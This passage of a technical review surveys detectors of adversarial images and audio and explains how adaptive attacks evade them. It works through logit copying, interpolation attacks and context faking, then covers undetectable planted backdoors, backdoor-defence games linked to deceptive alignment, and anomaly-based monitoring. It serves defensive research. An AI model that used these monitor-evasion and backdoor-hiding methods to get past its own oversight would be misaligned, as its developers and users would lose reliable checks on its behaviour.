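When attackers could not see the network, 98% of attacks on the classifier with the extra label succeeded, with a mean distortion of 5.3. The same procedure also succeeded 98% of the time against a classifier with no defence, with a distortion of 5.1. An attacker who could see the undefended classifier needed a distortion of only 2.05, so hiding the network did force attackers to alter images more. But nearly all of that increase came from hiding the classifier, and adding the detector raised the distortion by only 4%.

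For the detector on hidden layers, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Images that only just fooled the attacker's copy of the detector fooled the real one 84% of the time. Pushing them further past the boundary raised this to 98% and increased the distortion by 28%, though it was still invisible. The density check was even easier to fool, as an attacker with 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, did as well as one who knew everything.

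Attacks on the dropout detector transferred 90% of the time on MNIST, or 98% if the attacker accepted a distortion of 4.23, which is 15% more than an attacker with full knowledge needed. Carlini and Wagner counted this small gap in dropout's favour, because the randomness had already made the attack nearly as hard with full access as without it.

### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept proposing detectors. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) compares eight of them and sorts attackers by the same three levels of knowledge. Designers now test against adaptive attacks more often, though not always, and detectors still perform much worse under these attacks.

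Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested their own detector with and without attacks aimed at it. The detector measures how well an image matches each of 70 general text prompts, on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and looks for an abnormal pattern of matches. With one common image model and CIFAR-10 photographs, it ranked an altered image as more suspicious than a normal one in 98.6% to 99.9% of pairs, depending on the attack. In a separate comparison where the attacks also targeted the detector, this fell to between 77% and 82%. Guessing would give 50%.

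A detector with a score near 80% can still miss most attacks. In *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), a detector that ranked 79% of pairs correctly caught only 39% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 22% at 1%. It still did far better than the four standard detectors in the same tests, which used the classifier's confidence or its internal features. When attacks targeted those detectors directly, 97% to 100% of the altered images got through.

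The better detector is a second copy of the classifier, called a verifier, which the designers trained on attacks meant to fool both networks. The monitor raises an alarm if the verifier gives little support to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier, compared with 99.8% in a test without the adaptive training. The designers had also used typical activation patterns for each label to make the training attacks more convincing, but fewer attacks passed (51%) when they left the patterns out.

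The improvement was also limited to one kind of alteration. The verifier had trained on attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. When the attacker was limited by total $L_2$ distortion instead, 95.6% of altered CIFAR-10 images passed. This comparison is a little unfair to the verifier, because the $L_2$ limit was 3.0 and the pixel limit allows an $L_2$ distortion of at most about 1.7 on an image of that size, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the limit that the defender trained for.

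Some adaptive tests may also be too weak. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another. Across four attacks that took the detector into account, the transferred detector ranked about 88% of pairs correctly. It did worst (84%) against the attack that takes one step and best (91%) against the one that takes 100, a pattern that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list as a sign of a faulty attack. The one-step attack might evade the detector more often simply because it fools the classifier less often. But all four attacks also added the classifier and detector losses with fixed, equal weights, which can weaken an attack, so the 88% is probably too high.

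Other recent detectors look for traces that an attack leaves in a network's computation. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, build on the finding that an adversarial change often grows abruptly between a few successive layers, whereas harmless changes to an image grow more evenly. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, 88% of altered images had at least one jump larger than the normal range, compared with 4% of harmlessly transformed ones. Their evaluation includes adaptive attacks. The evaluation of *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector, also includes them and gives the attacker full access to both the detector and the classifier.

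*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records much more of the computation. For each image it builds a graph whose nodes are the active parts of the network and whose edges show how one part fed into another. A second network learns to tell normal graphs from abnormal ones. On CIFAR-10, this second network was right 97% to 99% of the time when trained and tested on the same kind of attack. It also did well on kinds it had not seen, which suggests that different attacks disturb the computation in similar ways.

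Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to keep the graph normal, which they list as a crucial next step. Their attacks could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, roughly ten times the limit in *Learning to Verify*, so the traces may have been unusually easy to see. The 2017 detector on hidden layers had a similar record, 99% on simple attacks, before anyone tested it against a strong one. A full trace gives the attacker more to imitate than a single layer does, which might make it harder to fake, but attacks that ignored the detector can't show how much harder.

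*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) similarly omits attackers who target its detector. It tests the detector only on familiar images, a different dataset and a different attack method. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined a prominent detector from 2018 and found a more basic flaw in its evaluation. The designers had tested it only on altered images, so a program that raised an alarm on every image would have got a perfect score.

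Altered images have become a practical problem for commercial AI models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made such images with a standard attack on publicly available image models, then gave them to six commercial models. They made hundreds of attempts to get the models to misidentify people or miss prohibited content, with success rates from 22% to 100%. They also reviewed defences and found none that is practical at scale, provably sound and robust to the relevant range of attacks.

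Some of the fooled models could still spot the alteration when asked. Shown an original portrait and its altered version side by side, they identified the two as different people, but when Zhang and colleagues asked which image was manipulated, the models picked the right one from its visible noise. Zhang and colleagues had limited the size of the change to keep the pictures looking natural, but they had not tried to evade a detector. The models had therefore detected a zero-knowledge adversary, the easiest of the three to catch.

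## Did later checks that two answers agree do better?

Dropout, the hardest check for attackers to evade in 2017, compares a classifier's answers with different random parts of it switched off. Over the next few years, researchers built other monitors that check for agreement. Some compared a model's answer on a whole recording with its answer on part of it, or its answers on an image with and without added noise. Others checked whether the objects in a photograph belonged together. These monitors are the closest precedents for comparing an AI agent's plan with its actions, and attackers who knew about them evaded most of them with little extra effort.

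Much of the evidence comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen defences that had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one, so they did not select only those they could break. The designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

### A recording and its first half

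An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that speech recognition software transcribes it as a different sentence. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a monitor that transcribes each recording twice, once in full and once from only the first half. If the short transcript doesn't match the beginning of the full one, the monitor raises an alarm. For one normal recording, the full transcript was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". For an altered recording, the full transcript was "hey google", but the first half gave "he is".

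The reasoning was that an attacker designs the noise to work on the whole recording, so cutting the recording spoils the effect. The monitor ranked an altered recording as more suspicious than a normal one in about 93% of pairs.

Yang and colleagues also attacked their own monitor. Altering only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time. Altering the two halves separately failed because the joined recording no longer produced the intended sentence. A third attack, which targeted the full transcript and the short one together, worked well if the attacker knew where the monitor would cut. The monitor then ranked only 52% to 64% of pairs correctly, depending on how it measured the mismatch, while guessing would give 50%. When the monitor cut at a random point, it ranked up to 89% of pairs correctly, and Yang and colleagues concluded that this version was robust.

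Tramèr and colleagues attacked that version. They made the transcripts agree at three cutting points, a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through, which was enough to make them agree at the points in between. Every attack succeeded, and the median distortion (the largest change to any value in the sound wave) rose from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536. Faking agreement therefore took about 1.12 times as much distortion, a ratio close to that for the learned detectors on handwritten digits.

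The attackers pushed the short transcript towards the start of the sentence they eventually wanted, rather than towards the full transcript. The full transcript is still wrong early in the search, so matching it would work against the attack.

The check was easy to fake because an attacker could make the first half of the recording transcribe as the first half of a false sentence. The monitor compares two transcripts that the software produced from a recording the attacker has altered. It never compares either transcript with what the speaker said.

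### Scores that should survive noise

The monitor in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's logits shift. Noise hardly changes the logits of a normal image, but it tends to push those of an altered image back towards the true label. The monitor detected 99% of standard attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs with under 1% false positives. Against an attacker who knew about the monitor and averaged over the noise, it detected 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives.

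To see why those attacks failed, let $y$ be the label that the classifier gives image $x$, let $i$ be any other label, and let $\delta$ be random noise. The monitor calculates how much ground $i$ gains on $y$, on average, when it adds the noise:

$$T_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\big(z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big) - \big(z(x)_i - z(x)_y\big)\big]$$

The second bracket doesn't depend on the noise, so it can come out of the average:

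$$T_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The term $s_2$ is label $y$'s lead over label $i$ without noise, and $s_1$ is $i$'s average lead over $y$ with noise, which is negative as long as $y$ stays ahead. On a normal image, noise barely reduces $y$'s lead, so the two terms almost cancel. The monitor raises an alarm if their sum is too large for any $i$.

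The invented numbers below show how different attacks would do if the threshold were 2.

| Image | Lead of $y$ without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead of $y$ with noise ($-s_1$) | $T_i$ | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Smallest change that flips the label | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 | yes |
| Attack that maximises confidence | 40 | 30 | 10 | yes |
| The same, averaged over noise | 40 | 36 | 4 | yes |
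| Attack with normal confidence and stability | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | no |

The attack with the smallest change has a small $s_2$, but noise changes its label, so $s_1$ is large. An attack that maximises the classifier's confidence has a small $s_1$ but a large $s_2$, because losing even a modest fraction of a very large lead is a large loss. Averaging over the noise, as Roth and colleagues did when they tested their monitor, reduces $s_1$ but doesn't stop $s_2$ from growing.

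The attacker needs an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability. Copying the logits of a normal image while averaging over the noise provides both, and the monitor caught none of the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues made this way. A version of the monitor that used ten kinds of noise took more computation but caught only 10% of the copies made without averaging, compared with 17% for the original. Each of its ten tests had to be more lenient to keep the overall false-positive rate the same.

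Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a very similar attack. They copied the average logits of all normal images with the target label, both with and without noise, rather than the logits of one image. The monitor caught at most 2.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flagged altered images less often than normal ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the monitor by replacing its formula with a neural network that reads the same logits, trained on their own imitations. It caught 62.7% of those imitations, but only 1.7% of attacks that targeted the new network. Further rounds of attack and retraining raised this to 2.9%, again at 5% false positives, so the formula's simplicity was not the problem. They argue that this kind of stability isn't tied to how classification works, since a classifier can be accurate without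 it and a wrong answer can still have it.

The argument may not hold for networks trained to resist adversarial examples, where imitating another image is much harder. Tramèr and colleagues think their attack would probably fail on these networks, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on them.

### Two requirements that seemed to conflict

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this kind of imitation by also requiring that an image have an adversarial example close by. Normal images almost always have one, so the researchers treated this weakness as evidence that nobody had tampered with the image.

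Their monitor adds noise to the image and checks that the classifier's answer barely changes. It then attacks the image and counts the steps needed to change the label. A normal image passes both tests because regions with wrong labels are close to it but lie in few directions, so random noise rarely reaches one while gradient descent finds one quickly. An altered image just past the boundary fails the noise test. If the attacker pushes it further past the boundary so that it withstands noise, the monitor needs too many steps to change its label.

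Yu and colleagues said an attacker could not meet both requirements at once, and their experiments seemed to support this. In one version of their attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, small search steps produced images that the noise test caught 59% of the time and the main step-counting test 21%. With steps ten times as large, the noise test caught 7% and the step-counting test 72%. The complete monitor caught at least 49% of attacks, whereas an earlier detector caught almost none under the same conditions. But in the worst case, the complete monitor missed about half of the attacks while wrongly flagging 20% of normal images.

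The attack behind these figures minimised the sum of four losses mentioned earlier, and its failure might have been a limitation of the search. The simpler attack by Tramèr and colleagues mixed a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$ with the original image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the mixture is the original image with its correct label. At $\alpha = 1$, it is stable but too far from the boundary. If a mixture was stable but too hard to change back, they moved it towards the original. If it was near the boundary but unstable, they moved it away from the original. Each move halved the remaining range. If a mixture failed both tests, they started again with a new adversarial example. An earlier version tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$ and sometimes missed a suitable mixture that a finer search would have found.

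The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the monitor detected none of the altered images. The two requirements had conflicted for the designers' attack, but they did not conflict in general. The designers' own description of normal images gave a reason to doubt a general conflict, because if a correctly labeled image can be stable and still close to a boundary, a mislabeled one might be too.

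This monitor counted steps as a stand-in for distance, but its steps varied greatly in length because the designers hadn't used the standard method, which fixes the step size. A classifier's slope can be 100,000 times smaller when it is very confident than when it is undecided, so many steps may cover very little distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard method would probably have made the defence more effective, but they didn't test it. The original monitor was already slow, taking about five seconds to check a normal image.

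### Detectors trained on attacks

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence with a separate detector for each label to withstand their attacks. On CIFAR-10, for example, the truck detector learned to accept normal pictures of trucks and reject pictures of anything else, including pictures altered to fool it.

One version of the monitor uses an ordinary classifier to choose a label and rejects the image if the detector for that label does not agree. The other version, which has no separate classifier, chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low.

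The designers' attack on the first version wasted some effort. After fooling the classifier, it raised the highest score among the wrong labels' detectors, even though the monitor uses only the detector for the label the classifier chose. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong label, made the classifier choose it, then raised that label's detector score. They repeated this for all nine wrong labels and kept the best result. At a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy, the share of images the system still handles correctly under attack, fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack on the second version reduced it from 55% to 37%.

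The agreement check did worse than the detectors did by themselves, probably because it never uses the true label's detector. Once the attacker has fooled the ordinary, undefended classifier, they only have to raise the wrong label's detector score above a threshold. With the detectors alone, that score must also be higher than the true label's.

Even 37% is lower than what a classifier achieves with standard adversarial training and no detector. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because the detectors' training taught those for wrong labels to reject altered images but didn't teach the one for the right label to keep accepting them. Training every detector on every attack might help.

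Still, this defence kept some of its accuracy, unlike the noise tests. Its designers had shown that if an attacker may change an image without limit, raising a detector's score produces a recognisable picture of the detector's label. A normal photograph of a truck is labelled "truck" and usually passes the monitor, so an attacker who is free to replace a dog with a truck can always get the wrong label past it. This suggests that getting the wrong label and passing the monitor can conflict only when the picture must still look like a dog. Checking stability under noise or closeness to a boundary doesn't create that conflict, but a detector that responds to visible features of trucks does at least some of the time, because satisfying it means making the picture look more like a truck.

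### Do the objects in a scene belong together?

Context checks test whether different parts of one image agree. An object detector finds and labels the objects in an image. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, give the example of a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that the detector mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Stop signs usually stand at junctions, near a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate, where a speed limit sign would look out of place.

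Their monitor describes each region of the picture by its own features and by its relations to other regions of the same object, other objects, the background and the whole scene. For every label, a small network learns to compress and reconstruct the descriptions that normally go with it. If the detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the network for speed limit signs reconstructs the description poorly, and the monitor raises an alarm. In most tests, when an altered region was compared with a normal one, the monitor ranked the altered region as more suspicious over 95% of the time. The attacker knew everything about the object detector but altered only one object or patch of background, and did not try to evade the monitor.

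Several of the same researchers then attacked their own idea. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) let the attacker change every pixel value in the picture by up to 10 out of 255. The attack first fools the object detector. It then searches for a nearby set of descriptions that the monitor would accept, and adjusts the picture to produce both those descriptions and the wrong label.

The attacks had three aims: giving an object the wrong label, hiding it, and making the detector report an object where there was only background. The table combines the reported figures for fooling the detector and for passing the monitor, which had a false-positive rate of 10%. PASCAL VOC and MS COCO are collections of photographs with labelled objects.

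| Images | Attacker's aim | Success with no monitor | Ordinary attack, with monitor | Adapted attack, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Wrong label | 97% | 19% | 80% |
| PASCAL VOC | Hide an object | 99% | 30% | 86% |
| PASCAL VOC | Add an object | 91% | 39% | 66% |
| MS COCO | Wrong label | 93% | 11% | 73% |
| MS COCO | Hide an object | 97% | 11% | 69% |
| MS COCO | Add an object | 78% | 15% | 57% |

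The monitor stopped most attacks that ignored it but only a minority of those designed for it. It still lowered the attacker's success rate by 13 to 29 percentage points. That is probably an overestimate of its strength, because the adapted attack took only about a dozen steps and other defences have lost much of their apparent robustness when attackers searched for longer.

The false scenes in the altered pictures make some sense. When Yin and colleagues got the program to label a car as a TV monitor, it also labelled part of the car park as a table. When they got it to label a car as a bicycle, it also detected a person on top. They hadn't asked for the table or the person, but the search produced both because they made the wrong label fit its surroundings.

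### When agreement is expensive to fake

Suppose a monitor compares two answers, $A$ and $B$, and an attacker wants $A$ to be some false answer $t$. To pass, the attacker must make $B$ equal $t$ as well. If the attacker can alter the material behind both answers, this adds one more condition to the search. The extra effort depends on how often a change that makes $A$ false makes $B$ false in the same way. When the answers came from a recording and its first half, the attack took 12% more effort. With the randomly thinned networks under dropout, a change that fooled one network often failed to fool another, and the attacker needed about five times the distortion on photographs.

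If the attacker can't affect $B$, searching helps only in cases where $B$ is already wrong. In every check in this section, the attacker could affect the second answer, because the check compared one part or version of the attacker's material with another.

An attacker may control only part of a picture. When Yin and colleagues repeated their attack on PASCAL VOC but altered only the target object or patch, success fell from 80% to 59% for wrong labels and from 66% to 33% for added objects, but only from 86% to 79% for hidden ones. They explain that removing an object seldom makes a scene inconsistent. On MS COCO, whose pictures contain more objects, attacks on the whole picture also tended to succeed less often as the number of objects rose.

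The surroundings weren't independent evidence even when the attacker left them alone, because the monitor calculates an object's relation to its surroundings partly from the object's own features. Altering the object therefore also alters the monitor's description of how well it fits in. For example, a person who puts a sticker on a stop sign may be able to change how this monitor relates the sign to a zebra crossing, even though they can't move the crossing.

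## Is there a reason in principle why such checks fail?

Attackers broke each of the detectors described so far with an attack designed for it. Many of these failures could also have been predicted from a general argument. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Most researchers had assumed that detecting an altered image was easier than classifying it correctly.

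### From a detector to a classifier

Some classifiers can reject an image instead of labelling it. Such a classifier is robust on an image $x$ at distance $e$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $e$ of $x$, either labels it correctly or rejects it. The requirement to label $x$ correctly rules out a classifier that rejects everything.

Tramèr uses this detector to build an ordinary classifier, which always gives a label. It handles a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$ as follows:

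1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the images within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $e$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $e/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. There are three cases:

- The detector accepts $\hat{x}$. Since $\hat{x}$ is within $e$ of $x$, the label is correct.
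- The detector rejects $\hat{x}$ but accepts some $x'$ within $e/2$ of it. The distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most $e/2 + e/2 = e$, so the label of $x'$ is correct.
- The detector rejects everything within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$. This can't happen, because $x$ itself is within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$.

The new classifier therefore correctly classifies every altered version of $x$ within $e/2$. If the detector is robust at distance $e$ on 75% of images, the classifier is robust at $e/2$ on at least 75% of them.

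Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Noise has to flip all three bits to turn one into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. It can also correct a single error by choosing the nearer valid message, for example 000 for 010. Similarly, a detector that is robust at distance $e$ accepts no wrongly labelled image within $e$ of the original. If an adversary moves the image by $e/2$, every accepted image within another $e/2$ is still within $e$ of the original, so it must have the right label.

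The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $e/2$, one can build a detector that rejects an image if any other image within $e/2$ of it gets a different label. To get a wrong label past this detector, the attacker needs an image whose whole neighbourhood has that wrong label. But if the attacker has moved the image by at most $e$, the neighbourhood includes a point halfway back to the original, which the classifier labels correctly. The drawback is that the detector also rejects normal images that lie too close to a decision boundary.

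Ignoring computing time, the option to raise an alarm therefore at most doubles the distance that a robust classifier can withstand. This doesn't contradict the fivefold increase that dropout achieved on photographs, because that increase was relative to an undefended classifier.

### Results that are too good

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use, because nobody knows an efficient way to search every image within a given distance when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr uses the proof to check whether published claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector's results imply a classifier much better than any that exists, either its designers have made an unreported breakthrough in classification or the results are wrong.

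This reasoning would be weak if unlimited computing time made robust classification easy. Tramèr says nobody knows whether it would, but some evidence suggests that the obstacle is a lack of training data. Adversarial training, the standard method of making classifiers robust, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images it trains on but does much worse on new ones. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

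Tramèr applied this test to fourteen published detectors. Many papers reported only error rates, so Tramèr calculated the minimum share of images handled correctly by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed up to 19% of attacks and flagged up to 20% of normal photographs, and its classifier was wrong 5% of the time, so at least 56% of images were handled correctly.

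For twelve of the fourteen, the claim implied a classifier better than the best available. One of the twelve is Neural-network Invariant Checking, proposed in *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The table shows some of the comparisons. Distances with a denominator of 255 measure the largest change to any pixel value, and the others are $L_2$ distances.

| Detector | Images | Claimed accuracy with the detector | Best classifier at half the distance |
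|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75% at 2.9 | 30% at 1.45 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56% at 4.0 | 10% at 2.0 |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 43% at 2.7 | 36% at 1.35 |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 96% at 4/255 | 85% at 2/255 |
| NIC | ImageNet | 68% at 2/255 | 55% at 1/255 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 76% at 10/255 | 30% at 5/255 |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 66% at 8/255 | 79% at 4/255 |

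The detector by Miller and colleagues would imply a classifier that is right two and a half times as often as the best one at the same distance. Raghuram and colleagues made an even less plausible claim about handwritten digits. They reported good results against changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label. Changes that large would usually let an attacker replace one digit with another.

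Such claims were made mainly because most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks. The comparison needs no new attack, so a reviewer could have made it before anyone broke the detectors.

### NIC's two kinds of invariant

NIC's method comes from software security. Programmers add assertions that stop a program if a value is impossible, such as a negative length. Control-flow integrity checks that each instruction is allowed to follow the one before it. Ma and colleagues looked for equivalents of these checks inside a neural network.

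A "value invariant" describes the activations that normal images produce at one layer. NIC learns it from normal images alone, so it doesn't need examples of attacks. A "provenance invariant" describes how activity at one layer normally leads to activity at the next. Learning this directly would be impractical, since a single layer can have 800,000 units. NIC instead attaches to each layer a small classifier that predicts the image's label from that layer alone, and learns which pairs of predictions normally occur at neighbouring layers.

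Suppose a network distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer responds to beaks, teeth and fur, and the next layer responds to two wings or four legs. The early layer may suggest a bat and the next a bird, because both have two wings. A change from dog to bird would be abnormal, so NIC would treat it as a sign of an attack.

For most of the eleven kinds of attack that Ma and colleagues tried, NIC caught over 90% of the adversarial images, and often all of them. It wrongly flagged at most about 4% of normal images in the smaller collections and 7% to 16% on ImageNet. But these attacks were not designed to evade NIC. An attack that Ma and colleagues designed with full knowledge of NIC needed 1.4 times as much distortion on handwritten digits and took 1,200 times as long to compute.

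Measured by distortion, the difficulty of faking was therefore 1.4, which is lower than for the density check or dropout on the same digits. Part of the more impressive-looking increase in time may reflect the attack. NIC can randomly scale and round the activations before checking them so that an attacker can't get useful gradients, but attackers have got round many such defences.

### What the comparison can't show

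A detector can have plausible results and still fail completely against attackers. "The Odds are Odd", in the last row of the table, claimed a result below the best classifier's accuracy, but attackers evaded its detector completely by copying the logits of normal images. It is therefore worth looking for better attacks even when a claim is plausible, though an implausible claim gives an extra reason to look.

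The theorem does fit the results that don't depend on the choice of attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can defeat it on a given image. The best certified detector that Tramèr considered handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with a limit of 8/255, and the best certified classifier handled 39% with a limit of 4/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%. This is what one would expect if detectors could withstand changes twice as large as classifiers can at the same accuracy, but it isn't conclusive, because unlimited computing time would certainly help with certification.

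The proof also requires a true distance, where two steps of $e/2$ never add up to more than $e$. The usual measure of a sticker or patch on an image, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, isn't one. Two small patches in opposite corners don't combine into one patch of twice the size, so the second case of the proof fails.

The theorem is also hard to apply to text and actions. The number of words that differ between two texts is a true distance, but an attacker who plants instructions in a web page doesn't have to keep the page close to an original. For actions, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a harmless one and a harmful one. The theorem therefore isn't evidence for or against monitors of agents.

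### A trainer who hides the behaviour

An adversary who trains the model can do more than alter inputs, and some proofs about this kind of adversary are more discouraging. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

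One way to do this uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The company adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The bank would not find the backdoor however many examples it tested, because it would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

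An inspector who reads the network might still notice the signature checker, which this method does not hide. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that even a full inspection would miss. It applies to networks whose first layer has random weights and whose last layer is the only one trained. The company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data, but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. To tell these weights from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume no efficient program can solve.

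If that assumption is right, no efficient property check on the weights can reliably detect the backdoor, because the backdoored network passes every such check about as often as one without a backdoor. The company also loses nothing by adding the backdoor.

The proofs for full inspection cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random features, whereas language models adjust all their layers in training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor would survive further training, although they proved that the signature backdoor can. The hidden pattern is also easy to steal, because its user activates it by adding the same key to every input, and an observer who sees one input before and after can work out the key.

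A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input and averages the classifier's answers, so that small changes to the input no longer matter. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and adding still more noise would eventually make the classifier useless.

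### When a monitor can win

These results concern a defender who inspects a model before using it. A monitor that runs during use also sees the input that activates the backdoor, known as the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
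2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can succeed only if the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look the same.

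With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on how flexible the functions are. This is usually measured by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible combination. The defender's best chance of winning is about $1 - d\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. The defence learns a new function from a random sample of the given function's answers, then compares the two functions on the suspicious input. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, the sample can be large enough to learn from but small enough to miss the altered answers, so the new function will probably give the original answer on the trigger. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

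The answer changes when the defender has limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any kind of function that a program can learn efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for logical circuits in general. The attacker can scramble a circuit so that the defender learns nothing from its structure beyond its behaviour and can't distinguish the altered answer on the trigger from any other.

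For decision trees, by contrast, a check that takes very little computation works even though the attacker knows it. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The monitor only has to count the bits read. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, a tree can have at most 1,000 leaves, and the monitor raises an alarm after 20 bits. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth or deeper with a probability of at most $2^{-20}$, so with 1,000 leaves the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

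Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $d_1$ in the original tree and $d_2$ in the altered one. Every input that gives the same answers to the questions on both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the attacker has changed the result for all of these inputs. They make up at least $2^{-(d_1+d_2)}$ of all inputs. If the attacker may change at most one result in $2^{40}$, about a trillion, then $d_1 + d_2$ must be at least 40. The original leaf is almost certainly less than 20 questions deep, so the new one must be more than 20 deep, and the monitor catches it.

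This invariant is hard to fake because a decision tree needs many splits to single out a rare input. To pass the check, the attacker would have to change the tree's output on many more inputs, which would make the backdoor easy to find in ordinary testing.

A similar check fails for logical formulas, which combine bits using AND and OR gates. The check raises an alarm whenever a gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, in which two formulas differ on only one input out of $2^n$. In the altered formula, every gate receives every possible combination at least one time in eight on random inputs, so the input that triggers the difference produces no unusual combination at any gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never true. NIC's checks of single layers and pairs of neighbouring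 layers are local in a similar way, and might miss an anomaly spread across the whole network.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well when it recognises training and badly when it doesn't. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because a deceptive model's bad behaviour would come from its design and training data, not from a trigger someone picked at random. A defence that learns a fresh copy of the model might therefore learn the same bad behaviour. But a developer, unlike the defender in the game, can examine the whole training process.

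### Good outcomes for the wrong reason

Counting a tree's questions checks how the function reached its answer. ARC hopes to do something similar for large AI systems. In its example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. The monitor would first find an explanation of why the cameras normally show the diamond, namely that it stays where it is and reflects light. For each new prediction, the monitor would test whether that explanation still applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom copy, the explanation fails even though the picture is the same, because the original diamond is no longer there.

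This would be an exceptionally strong invariant. ARC suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, then plausibly nobody has stolen it. If so, no attack could achieve the adversary's goal and also pass the check.

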